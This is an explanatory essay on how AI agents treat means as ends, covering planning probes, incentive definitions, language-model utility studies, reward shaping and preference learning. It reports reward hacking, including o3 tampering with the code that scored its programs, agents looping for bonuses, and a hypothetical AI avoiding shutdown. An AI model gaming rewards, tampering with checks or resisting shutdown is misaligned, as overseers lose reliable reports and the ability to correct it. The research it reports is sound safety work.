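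In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one set of probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another set predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves that the probes couldn't extract from the board alone.

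Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the predictions became steadily more accurate, as they would if the network were using the time to improve its plan.

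A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then changed the activity to remove the short route from the network's plan and mark the start of the long one. They counted a change as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. Changing the player's planned route succeeded in 90% to 99% of puzzles, depending on the layer of the network, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box succeeded in 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The plans the probes detected therefore influenced what the network did.

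In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a similar network's plans without probes. Each layer of the network contains 32 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the board. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in one particular direction. The researchers identified 59 of these "path channels" among the network's 96 channels. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to there being more path channels.

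The network also keeps plans in order when two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Some channels store the later push until the first box has gone, and the network then transfers it to the channels that control its next few moves.

### Whether the activations act as values

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network builds a route. Activity starts near boxes and targets, and the network's connections extend it from square to square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. In one puzzle, a route growing backwards from a target ran into a wall. The negative activity weakened that branch until another replaced it and connected with the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

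On each square, the direction with the strongest activity then suppresses the others, and this determines which route remains. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

In these respects, the activity behaves like the value of an action. Targets raise the activity of the steps that lead to them, obstacles lower it, and the network keeps the step with the higher activity. Unlike temporal-difference learning, which spreads value back over many episodes, this network spreads activity along a route while it decides on a move.

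However, the activity doesn't measure expected reward. In training, every move reduces the reward by 0.1, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but the activity doesn't fall with the length of the route. The network usually takes the shorter route because it extends each one only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The competition also has built-in biases, such as a slight preference for down over right when two routes are equally good. The activity determines which partial plan survives, but a plan can win by connecting first even when another would bring more reward.

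Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. Their interventions are good evidence of the search. Whether the network pursues a goal depends more on definitions, because it learned only one task, with one kind of goal. The experiments can't show whether it would pick different subgoals if it had to do something else with the boxes.

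These networks are also unusually easy to study. Their channels match the squares of the board, and researchers could inspect all 96 by hand, though they couldn't interpret 21 of them. A large language model has no board to match its activity against and handles far more kinds of task. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks of the same design, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another simple game and in a different type of network. But Bush and colleagues say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues also consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise for a goal.

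## Testing whether an agent values a state as a means

Suppose a delivery robot stops at the workshop on every trip. It may stop because parcels fastened there are more likely to arrive intact, or because its designer gave it a reward just for being there. An observer can't tell which is true from ordinary trips alone. Breaking the connection between the stop and the parcel's safety can help distinguish the two, because a robot that values the workshop only as a means then has no reason to go there. Adams and Dickinson applied this idea to rats by making the food pellets unpleasant and checking whether the rats still pressed the lever that had delivered them.

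For AI systems, researchers have developed the idea using causal diagrams. They have also asked language models to compare situations and checked whether the values the models place on means are consistent with the values they place on the ends.

### Variables an agent has a reason to control

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe an agent's situation with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, at least one for its utility, and others for further facts that matter. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. For the robot that needs its parcel to arrive intact, a small diagram has two branches:

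- decision → parcel fastened → parcel intact (utility)
- decision → arrival time

This assumes that a stop protects the parcel only by getting it fastened, and that the robot gains nothing by arriving early.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its effect on that variable alone can change its utility. To check for one, keep the agent's best decision as it is, but give the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

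E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

The robot's best decision is to stop, which gives an expected utility of 0.8. If it stopped but the parcel stayed loose, as it would on a direct trip, the expected utility would be 0.5. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on fastening. If it stopped but still arrived as early as on a direct trip, the expected utility would remain 0.8, so it has no such incentive on arrival time, and arriving later is only a side effect of stopping.

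For the robot that has to deliver before noon, utility depends on arrival time and not on fastening. Its best decision is to drive straight to the address, which has an expected utility of 0.6. If it drove straight but arrived as late as it would after a stop, its expected utility would fall to 0.2. This robot therefore has an incentive on arrival time but none on fastening.

The diagram is often enough without the numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that an instrumental control incentive on X is possible under some set of probabilities exactly when the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. Even with such a chain, some probabilities create no incentive. If loose parcels survived as often as fastened ones, for example, the robot would have no incentive to get its parcel fastened.

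The main example is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on next. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. It has no such incentive on the opinions the user started with, because its posts can't change those.

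Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on if earlier posts had not influenced them.

A diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, and if an arrow is missing, the analysis can miss an incentive altogether. The definition also concerns optimal policies, so finding an incentive doesn't prove that a particular trained system acts on it.

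### Outcomes an agent acts for

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention behind the choice an agent actually made. In their basic definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would have made that action just as good for the agent. In symbols, suppose the agent followed policy π and could have followed π′. It intended the outcomes Y if Y is a smallest set for which

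E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π]

Let π be stopping at the workshop and π′ be driving straight to the address. If the parcel were fastened on a direct trip too, that trip would have an expected utility of 0.8. The condition 0.8 ≤ 0.8 holds, so the robot intended to get the parcel fastened. If a direct trip took as long as one with a stop, its expected utility would still be 0.5. The condition 0.8 ≤ 0.5 is false, so the robot did not intend to arrive later.

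The definition uses a set of outcomes because an agent may act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would keep her money if she expected only one of these benefits. All three belong in the set, but the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not. The full definition covers only the circumstances in which the agent's choice matters, so a recommender doesn't intentionally keep someone watching if that person has fallen asleep with the app on.

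Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical condition as an instrumental control incentive: a chain of arrows must run from the decision through the outcome to the utility. They take this to show that their definition of intention captures instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. For example, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and work the espresso machine.

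However, an agent can also intend an outcome that it values for its own sake. A robot rewarded for having its parcel fastened would intend to get it fastened, and so would a robot that needed the parcel to arrive intact. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to guarantee that the parcel will arrive intact, for example by sending it in a padded crate. The table shows what three robots would do if each drove straight to the address whenever it had nothing to gain from a stop.

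| What brings a reward | Ordinary trip | Parcel already fastened | Parcel certain to arrive intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intact parcel | Stops | Drives straight | Drives straight |
| A fastened parcel | Stops | Drives straight | Stops |
| Being at the workshop | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Only the robot that values fastening purely as a means changes its behaviour in both tests. In a short test, a habit could still look like a terminal goal, since a robot with stored values might keep stopping at first.

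### Tests on a game agent and GPT-4

Researchers rarely know a trained system's utility or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition: an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the agent does. This agrees with their main definition if the agent adapts optimally to every change and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

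The behavioural definition was applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right, past obstacles, to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin could not fully explain why it ran there. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was put in front of it. By this test, the second agent intended to get the coin, although the two agents would have behaved much the same on ordinary levels.

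Ward and colleagues also tried the method on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

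In another test, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana right away, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

This last result shows that GPT-4 can follow a plan with a subgoal, but a system that valued hearing "monkey" for its own sake would also have moved on after hearing it. A better test would have the user say "banana" first and check whether GPT-4 still tried to get the user to say "monkey". The instructions gave GPT-4 both the goal and the means, so it didn't have to find the subgoal itself.

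Changing a prompt can also give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make C-4. A researcher can put a coin in front of a game agent without changing much else, but can tell a language model about an outcome only in words, which may affect its answer in other ways.

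### Fitting a value function to stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for means and ends in language models' stated preferences. They gave each model pairs of short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the descriptions in both orders. From the answers, they estimated a utility for each description, allowing for some random variation. The more consistently a model preferred one description to another, the further apart their utilities were.

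For their test of instrumentality, they wrote 20 small Markov processes, each with two starting states and two final states. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting states are working hard for a promotion and making little effort, and that the final states are getting the promotion and missing it. Hard work leads to the promotion 70% of the time, and little effort leads to it 20% of the time. If the promotion has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0, and if the starting states matter only for what they lead to, their values should be:

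- Working hard: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- Making little effort: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

Even if the final utilities aren't 1 and 0, the gap between the starting states' utilities should be half the gap between the final states' utilities, because the probabilities differ by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues found the final-state rewards that best fit each model's utilities, then measured the remaining error. A model that rated hard work at 0.65 and little effort at 0.25 would fit well. A model that rated them at 0.2 and 0.7 would fit badly, because it would give a higher utility to the starting state that was less likely to lead to its preferred final state.

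The misfit fell substantially as models' scores rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The most capable models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were released in 2024, and much stronger ones have been released since.

Mazeika and colleagues then replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work, for example, made a promotion less likely. The misfit stayed high even for capable models, so the original result wasn't due to a fitting method that could match any set of utilities. The models also weren't rating all four states alike, because equal utilities would fit any probabilities perfectly.

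### What a good fit leaves open

A good fit may reflect what a model has learned about the world rather than its goals. Language models learn from text in which people approve of hard work and are pleased to be promoted. A model could reproduce both judgements without basing either on the other. Its utilities would still fit, because people's opinions of hard work already reflect where it tends to lead. The unrealistic probabilities can't rule this out, since copied judgements would also match the real probabilities and fail to match the altered ones.

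A more direct test would change what the model believes. A researcher could tell it that the next promotion will go to someone drawn at random, then check whether it still prefers hard work to little effort. If the model valued hard work only for the promotion, that preference should disappear.

The calculation is also the same as for a lottery with a 70% chance of a promotion. In a separate experiment, Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models rate lotteries closer to their expected utility. Both results could come from a general ability to weigh likely outcomes. The test doesn't show where a chain of means ends, either. The promotion counts as a final state only because the process stops there, but a person might want it for the money.

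The largest gap is between stating a preference and acting on it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models some open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But the models only had to name a painting, without doing anything to save it.

### Whether preferred outcomes make models try harder

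Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for the outcomes they said they preferred. They estimated utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the stated preferences were highly consistent.

Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four kinds of writing task, such as essays and translations, and presented each as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a certain country. The model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. For the first entry, writing well was a means to an outcome the model had said it preferred. A panel of three other language models compared the entries without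 knowing about the outcomes.

For comparison, the researchers also tried other changes to the instructions. The next table leaves out ties.

| Change to the instructions | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | No encouragement | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
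| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' essays, although the models could write better and the judges could tell when they did. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing changed this result. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent stated preferences are not evidence of motives that affect behaviour elsewhere.

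Vroom's theory suggests another possible explanation. A model that treated the competition as fictional would not expect winning to affect the outcome, so it would have no reason to try harder, even if its preferences were real.

The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests that they didn't ignore the stakes. An agent that valued good writing for its consequences might do the same. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so a learned aversion to the subject could have the same effect. They also did not test the most advanced models available, and they note that such motives might appear in other settings.

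### How stable the preferences are

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which tied the models' stated choices more closely to their actions. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. For a given length of output, they generally chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

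These findings support Mazeika and colleagues' claim that preferences become more coherent as models improve. But the models chose between tasks, not between steps towards a later result, so the experiments don't test whether the models value anything as a means.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) suggests that a fixed list of outcomes can make models look more coherent than they are. It varied the statements in steps, so that each version of an option should be better than the last. A model is incoherent if it prefers A to B and an improved A+ to A, but prefers B to A+. On this test, models were less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had reported, and the results suggest that a model's reasoning matters more to its coherence than its size does. The same approach could test how models value means. If hard work is attractive because it brings a 70% chance of promotion, an 80% chance should make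 it more attractive.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences stay the same across different tasks in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices both on their own and within tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rankings of similar outcomes often changed. The models' exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region they treated as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

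Such shifts matter because the instrumentality test depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. Suppose that when a model is writing a news article, its utility for hard work falls from 0.7 to 0.45, while its utilities for little effort (0.2) and the two final states (1 and 0) stay the same. The model would still rank the four states in the same order, but its utilities would no longer fit the value function well. Trhlik and colleagues compared separate outcomes, not chains of events, so their results don't show how much the fit would change in practice.

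## What happens when a means is treated as an end

A robot that keeps stopping at the workshop when its parcel is certain to arrive intact must value the stop itself. Sometimes its designer intended this. A robot rewarded only at the customer's door may fail hundreds of times before it learns anything, so the designer adds a bonus at the workshop to give it something to learn from sooner. Researchers call this reward shaping.

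### Bonuses for subgoals

If an agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, it may learn to do that instead of reaching the final outcome. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle to a goal. Marklund and colleagues recount that the agent received a reward for moving closer to the goal rather than for reaching it, and learned to ride in circles. It received rewards on the part of each circle that brought it nearer and lost none when it rode away. In a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, the agent received a reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap.

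In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to design bonuses that don't have this effect. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds this bonus to its reward:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

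[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true of a discounted task that never ends, because γⁿ shrinks towards 0. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses shift the total for every policy by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

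Suppose the workshop has a potential of 0.5, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The robot gets 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 for arriving. If it leaves on the next step, it gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which discounting reduces to −0.45, so the total for the visit is zero. If it never leaves, it gets 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 on every later step, and the discounted sum of these penalties is also −0.45. In the bicycle example, a potential based on distance would penalize riding away as much as it rewarded riding closer. Without discounting, the rewards and penalties over a full circle would sum to zero.

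The proof is about the best policy, and an agent can still be misled while it is learning. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, describe a problem with tasks that can end early, such as when a walking robot falls over. Because the potential has to be 0 once a run ends, the last step adds −Φ(s) to the reward. This term is a penalty if the potentials are positive, even when the agent reaches the goal, and a bonus if they are negative (such as minus the distance left to travel), even when the robot falls over.

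Serris and colleagues instead tried rewarding the agent once for each intermediate goal on a planned route. The agent can't gain by circling back for the same bonus, but it may still make a detour to collect one, so this approach lacks potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy won't change. Their version, which learns a separate value for each intermediate goal and adds them up, had the best average results across five simulated tasks. Potential-based shaping performed poorly in the tasks that could end early.

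### How a small bonus can ruin a policy

Marklund and colleagues study bonuses that the agent gets to keep. They call it conflation when a reward function mixes a state's reward with its value. If r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy and r̂ is the "proxy" reward that the agent actually receives, then r̂ conflates the two when

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't change which policy is best.

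Conflation might seem harmless, since it rewards the agent for being where a person would want it to be. Marklund and his co-authors disprove this with an example that has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε on each step, and otherwise remains where it is.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. An agent that moves on reaches the terminal goal on the next step.
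- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal for any length of time, but it cannot stay at the terminal goal.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, so it earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 102 steps. This is about 0.19 per step, the best possible average. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

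If the proxy gives a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal and is otherwise correct, the full cycle earns (1 + 20) ÷ 102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy reward therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step. The same would happen with a proxy reward of 0.2 at the instrumental goal, a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal.

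Slight conflation produces a proxy reward of this size. With the value of the common state set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. The instrumental goal's value is so far above the common state's because the instrumental goal leads straight to a reward of 20. The next table shows what the agent would do at different degrees of conflation.

| Degree of conflation (β) | Proxy reward at the instrumental goal | Proxy reward per step from the full cycle | Agent's best choice by the proxy | True reward per step |
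|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | Full cycle | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Full cycle | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 | Stay | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Stay | −1 |

The switch happens at a β of about 0.061. For large M and small ε, the agent stays when β exceeds roughly ε + 1/M, which is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 here. Less conflation is therefore enough to make the agent stay when the terminal goal is rarer or more valuable.

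Marklund et al.'s first theorem generalizes this result. However small the degree of conflation, the agent will do as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The bounds in the proof are conservative. For β = 0.1, they require M to be above 900, although the table shows the same failure at M = 20.

### Two conditions that make conflation dangerous

Marklund and his co-authors suggest that other environments are sensitive to conflation if they have the same two kinds of states as the example: high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that it can visit often but whose reward is well below average.

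Two changes to the example show why both matter. If the agent always left the common state after one step, the cycle would take three steps and earn 21 ÷ 3 = 7 per step under the proxy. Staying at the instrumental goal would still earn 1 per step, so the agent would complete the cycle. If the agent instead had to leave the instrumental goal after one step, it would collect the undeserved reward only on its way to the terminal goal.

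The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and his co-authors leave a more general result to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the danger. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder partly by asking patients to resist a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. An AI therapist rewarded for each short period of resistance could keep asking for short periods, because a cured patient would bring it no more reward. In the second case, people want an AI system to shut down and reward it for steps towards doing so. The system could then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. It would avoid shutdown because of a faulty reward, whereas the usual worry is that a system would avoid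 shutdown to pursue some other goal.

### Learning rewards from people's choices

Designers often can't write down a reward function and instead have a program learn one from people's choices. In the standard method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The program looks for rewards that best predict these choices, using the formula

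P(first clip chosen) = σ(total reward in first clip − total reward in second clip)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a probability. Equal totals give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

The formula counts only what happens during a clip, but people also consider where the agent is heading. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. If neither clip reaches the treasure, the formula predicts no preference, but people will probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. The program can fit that choice only by assigning a reward to squares near the treasure, which treats a means as an end.

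Marklund and colleagues prove how far this can go. Suppose a person compares a move from state s to state a with a move from s to state b, and judges each by its reward so far plus the value of the state it reaches. The person then chooses the first move with probability

σ([r(s) + V(a)] − [r(s) + V(b)]) = σ(V(a) − V(b))

The standard formula uses r̂(a) − r̂(b) where the person's choices depend on V(a) − V(b). With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward therefore equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 1/100, an agent trained on this reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the program would learn a mixture of reward and value. Whether the agent still gets stuck depends on the proportion of value in the mixture.

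Treating a means as an end doesn't always do harm. On simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and his co-authors found that agents trained on a learned reward sometimes did slightly better than agents trained on the true one. They suggest this was because the learned reward was positive for any behaviour that was usually followed by high reward. In that comparison, a program chose between clips of the agent's behaviour by their true reward alone, so a means can come to be treated as an end even without a person looking ahead.

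People's choices also helped in Enduro, a racing game. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained by a similar method on the game's own score. A driver in Enduro can overtake again and again, so the game lacks the rare reward that makes conflating means with ends dangerous.

### Stuck on the ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found cases where a learned reward did make agents perform badly. They trained agents on nine games and normally kept collecting new comparisons as the agents learned. As a test, they also froze the final reward functions from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. During training,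 their learned reward rose while their actual scores collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. Marklund and his co-authors describe a video in which one of these agents climbs to the top of the ladder and stays there. The learned reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder, which suggests the reward reflects the value of getting nearer to the key. The case also fits their two conditions, since the agent can finish the level only once but can be at the top of the ladder repeatedly. In Private Eye, an agent paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

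The ladder example doesn't show that people's foresight was to blame, because in most of these experiments a program chose between clips by their game score. A reward function learned from such choices can still pick up whatever tends to come before a reward. But people's choices caused similar trouble. The people who compared clips were told to judge only the outcome they could see, yet they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where agents got trapped in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

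### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue a means too far when its reward function is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a maze game that rewarded the agent only for opening chests. Opening each chest used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with more keys than chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for, although collecting a key had never itself been rewarded. The agent may simply have stored a value for keys during training and kept acting on it after extra keys stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin is another of their examples.

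More varied training, including mazes with plenty of keys, would discourage the key collector's habit. Its reward function is correct, so it would get nothing for the extra keys and would lose time collecting them. The agent on the ladder needs a different reward function. It gets its learned reward for as long as it stays there, so more training on the same function would only reinforce its behaviour.

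### Evidence from language models

Language models can also be rewarded for means, as when a process reward model scores each step of a written solution. The 2025 PURE paper reported that training on the sum of these scores failed early because the models learned to produce high-scoring steps instead of solving the problem. This resembles the three-state example, since a model can finish a problem only once but can keep adding steps. PURE instead scores a solution by its worst remaining step, so extra steps can't raise the total.

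Models also exploit rewards for finished work. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code that timed or scored its programs instead of improving the programs. This is not quite the same as treating a means as an end, though it is related, because a high score is a sign of a good program rather than a step towards writing one.

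Neither case shows that a language model would still pursue a means that no longer brought a reward or served any purpose.

### Separating reward from value

One remedy is to use a more accurate model of how people choose. Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed in 2024 that people judge a clip by the rewards they see plus the value of the state where it ends:

score of a clip = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

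The probability of choosing a clip depends on the difference between the two scores. Van Roy notes that a program can learn both the reward function and the value function from people's choices.

Suppose that in the three-state example, both clips start in the common state, and the agent moves to the instrumental goal in one but stays put in the other. A person will almost always choose the first clip, because the instrumental goal's value is 18.63 higher than the common state's. The standard method would estimate that its reward is 18.63 higher too.

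Now suppose one clip shows two steps in the common state and then one at the instrumental goal, and the other shows three steps at the instrumental goal. Both clips end in the same state, so their final values cancel. The rewards before that state total 0 in the first clip and −2 in the second, so the person picks the first with probability 0.88. This choice implies that the instrumental goal's reward is 1 lower than the common state's. No single number for the instrumental goal can fit both this choice and the previous one, but a reward of −1 and a separate, much higher value can.

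The remedy depends on people choosing roughly as the formula describes. It also has to be precise, because attributing about 6% of value to reward was enough to ruin the policy in the example. Marklund and his co-authors accept that separating value from reward perfectly may be too difficult.

People's feedback may also reflect how good an action is compared with the best one available, in which case a program could treat it as the action's advantage under the best policy. Advantage is a much safer reward than value. In the three-state example, moving on from the instrumental goal has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1.19, so the agent has no reason to stay. Using advantage as the reward follows the same principle as potential-based shaping, with each state's value as its potential.

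Bradley Knox and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that exact advantages, used as rewards, leave the best policy unchanged. But they found that agents trained on learned approximations did poorly in a set of tasks that end. The best actions should all score exactly 0, so if an error gives a small positive score to a repeatable move, a loop may become more attractive than finishing the task.

de Font-Reaulx proposes that programs should also learn why a person values something. A program that sees Miriam get a flu vaccination might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then have no way of working out that she wants to avoid flu, or that she would welcome another way of doing so. A model of her beliefs about what causes what would allow both inferences. It would also raise a question that he leaves open. If someone smokes because they wrongly believe it is harmless, should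 an AI system help them smoke, or go by what they would want if they knew the facts?

A simpler approach is to keep asking people for feedback while the agent learns. Ibarz and his co-authors found lasting failures only when they had stopped updating the reward function. When they kept updating it, new exploits soon appeared in the clips that people compared, and those comparisons made the exploits less rewarding. Christiano and his co-authors found a similar problem in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

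This approach works only if whoever compares the clips can recognise the exploit. Someone who sees a second or two of an agent near the top of a ladder may well think it is about to get the key. Marklund et al. add that fixing one bad behaviour may just lead the agent to pursue another instrumental goal, which would need its own fix.

### Do subgoals come with their own limits?

If treating a means as an end causes harm, an agent that treats its means only as means may be safer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue for this in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, using the example of a cook who wants only to bake a chocolate cake and goes out to buy cocoa powder. The cook doesn't care if the oven melts and the eggs break after the cake is done, but if this happens during the trip for cocoa, there will be no cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore has an unstated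 limit, that the cook must not ruin the other things the cake requires.

An agent that chooses by value already respects this limit. The cook assigns a high value to having cocoa and whole eggs, and a low value to having cocoa and broken eggs. The limit disappears if someone rewards the cook only for having cocoa, because both states then have the same value. To this extent, the argument is consistent with the work on conflation.

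Wentworth and Lorell then imagine a chef whose only goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow or what the other chefs will need, so the chef has reason to avoid wasting ingredients, keep plates clean and put the eggs back where the others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people understand and correct it.

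Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any task in the restaurant. A chef who avoided interfering with anyone's access to them would rarely get in the way, whatever the others were trying to do. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest building an AI system with no terminal goal, which would pursue subgoals only within the limits that most subgoals share. They offer this as a direction for research and have not yet defined those limits or tested the idea.

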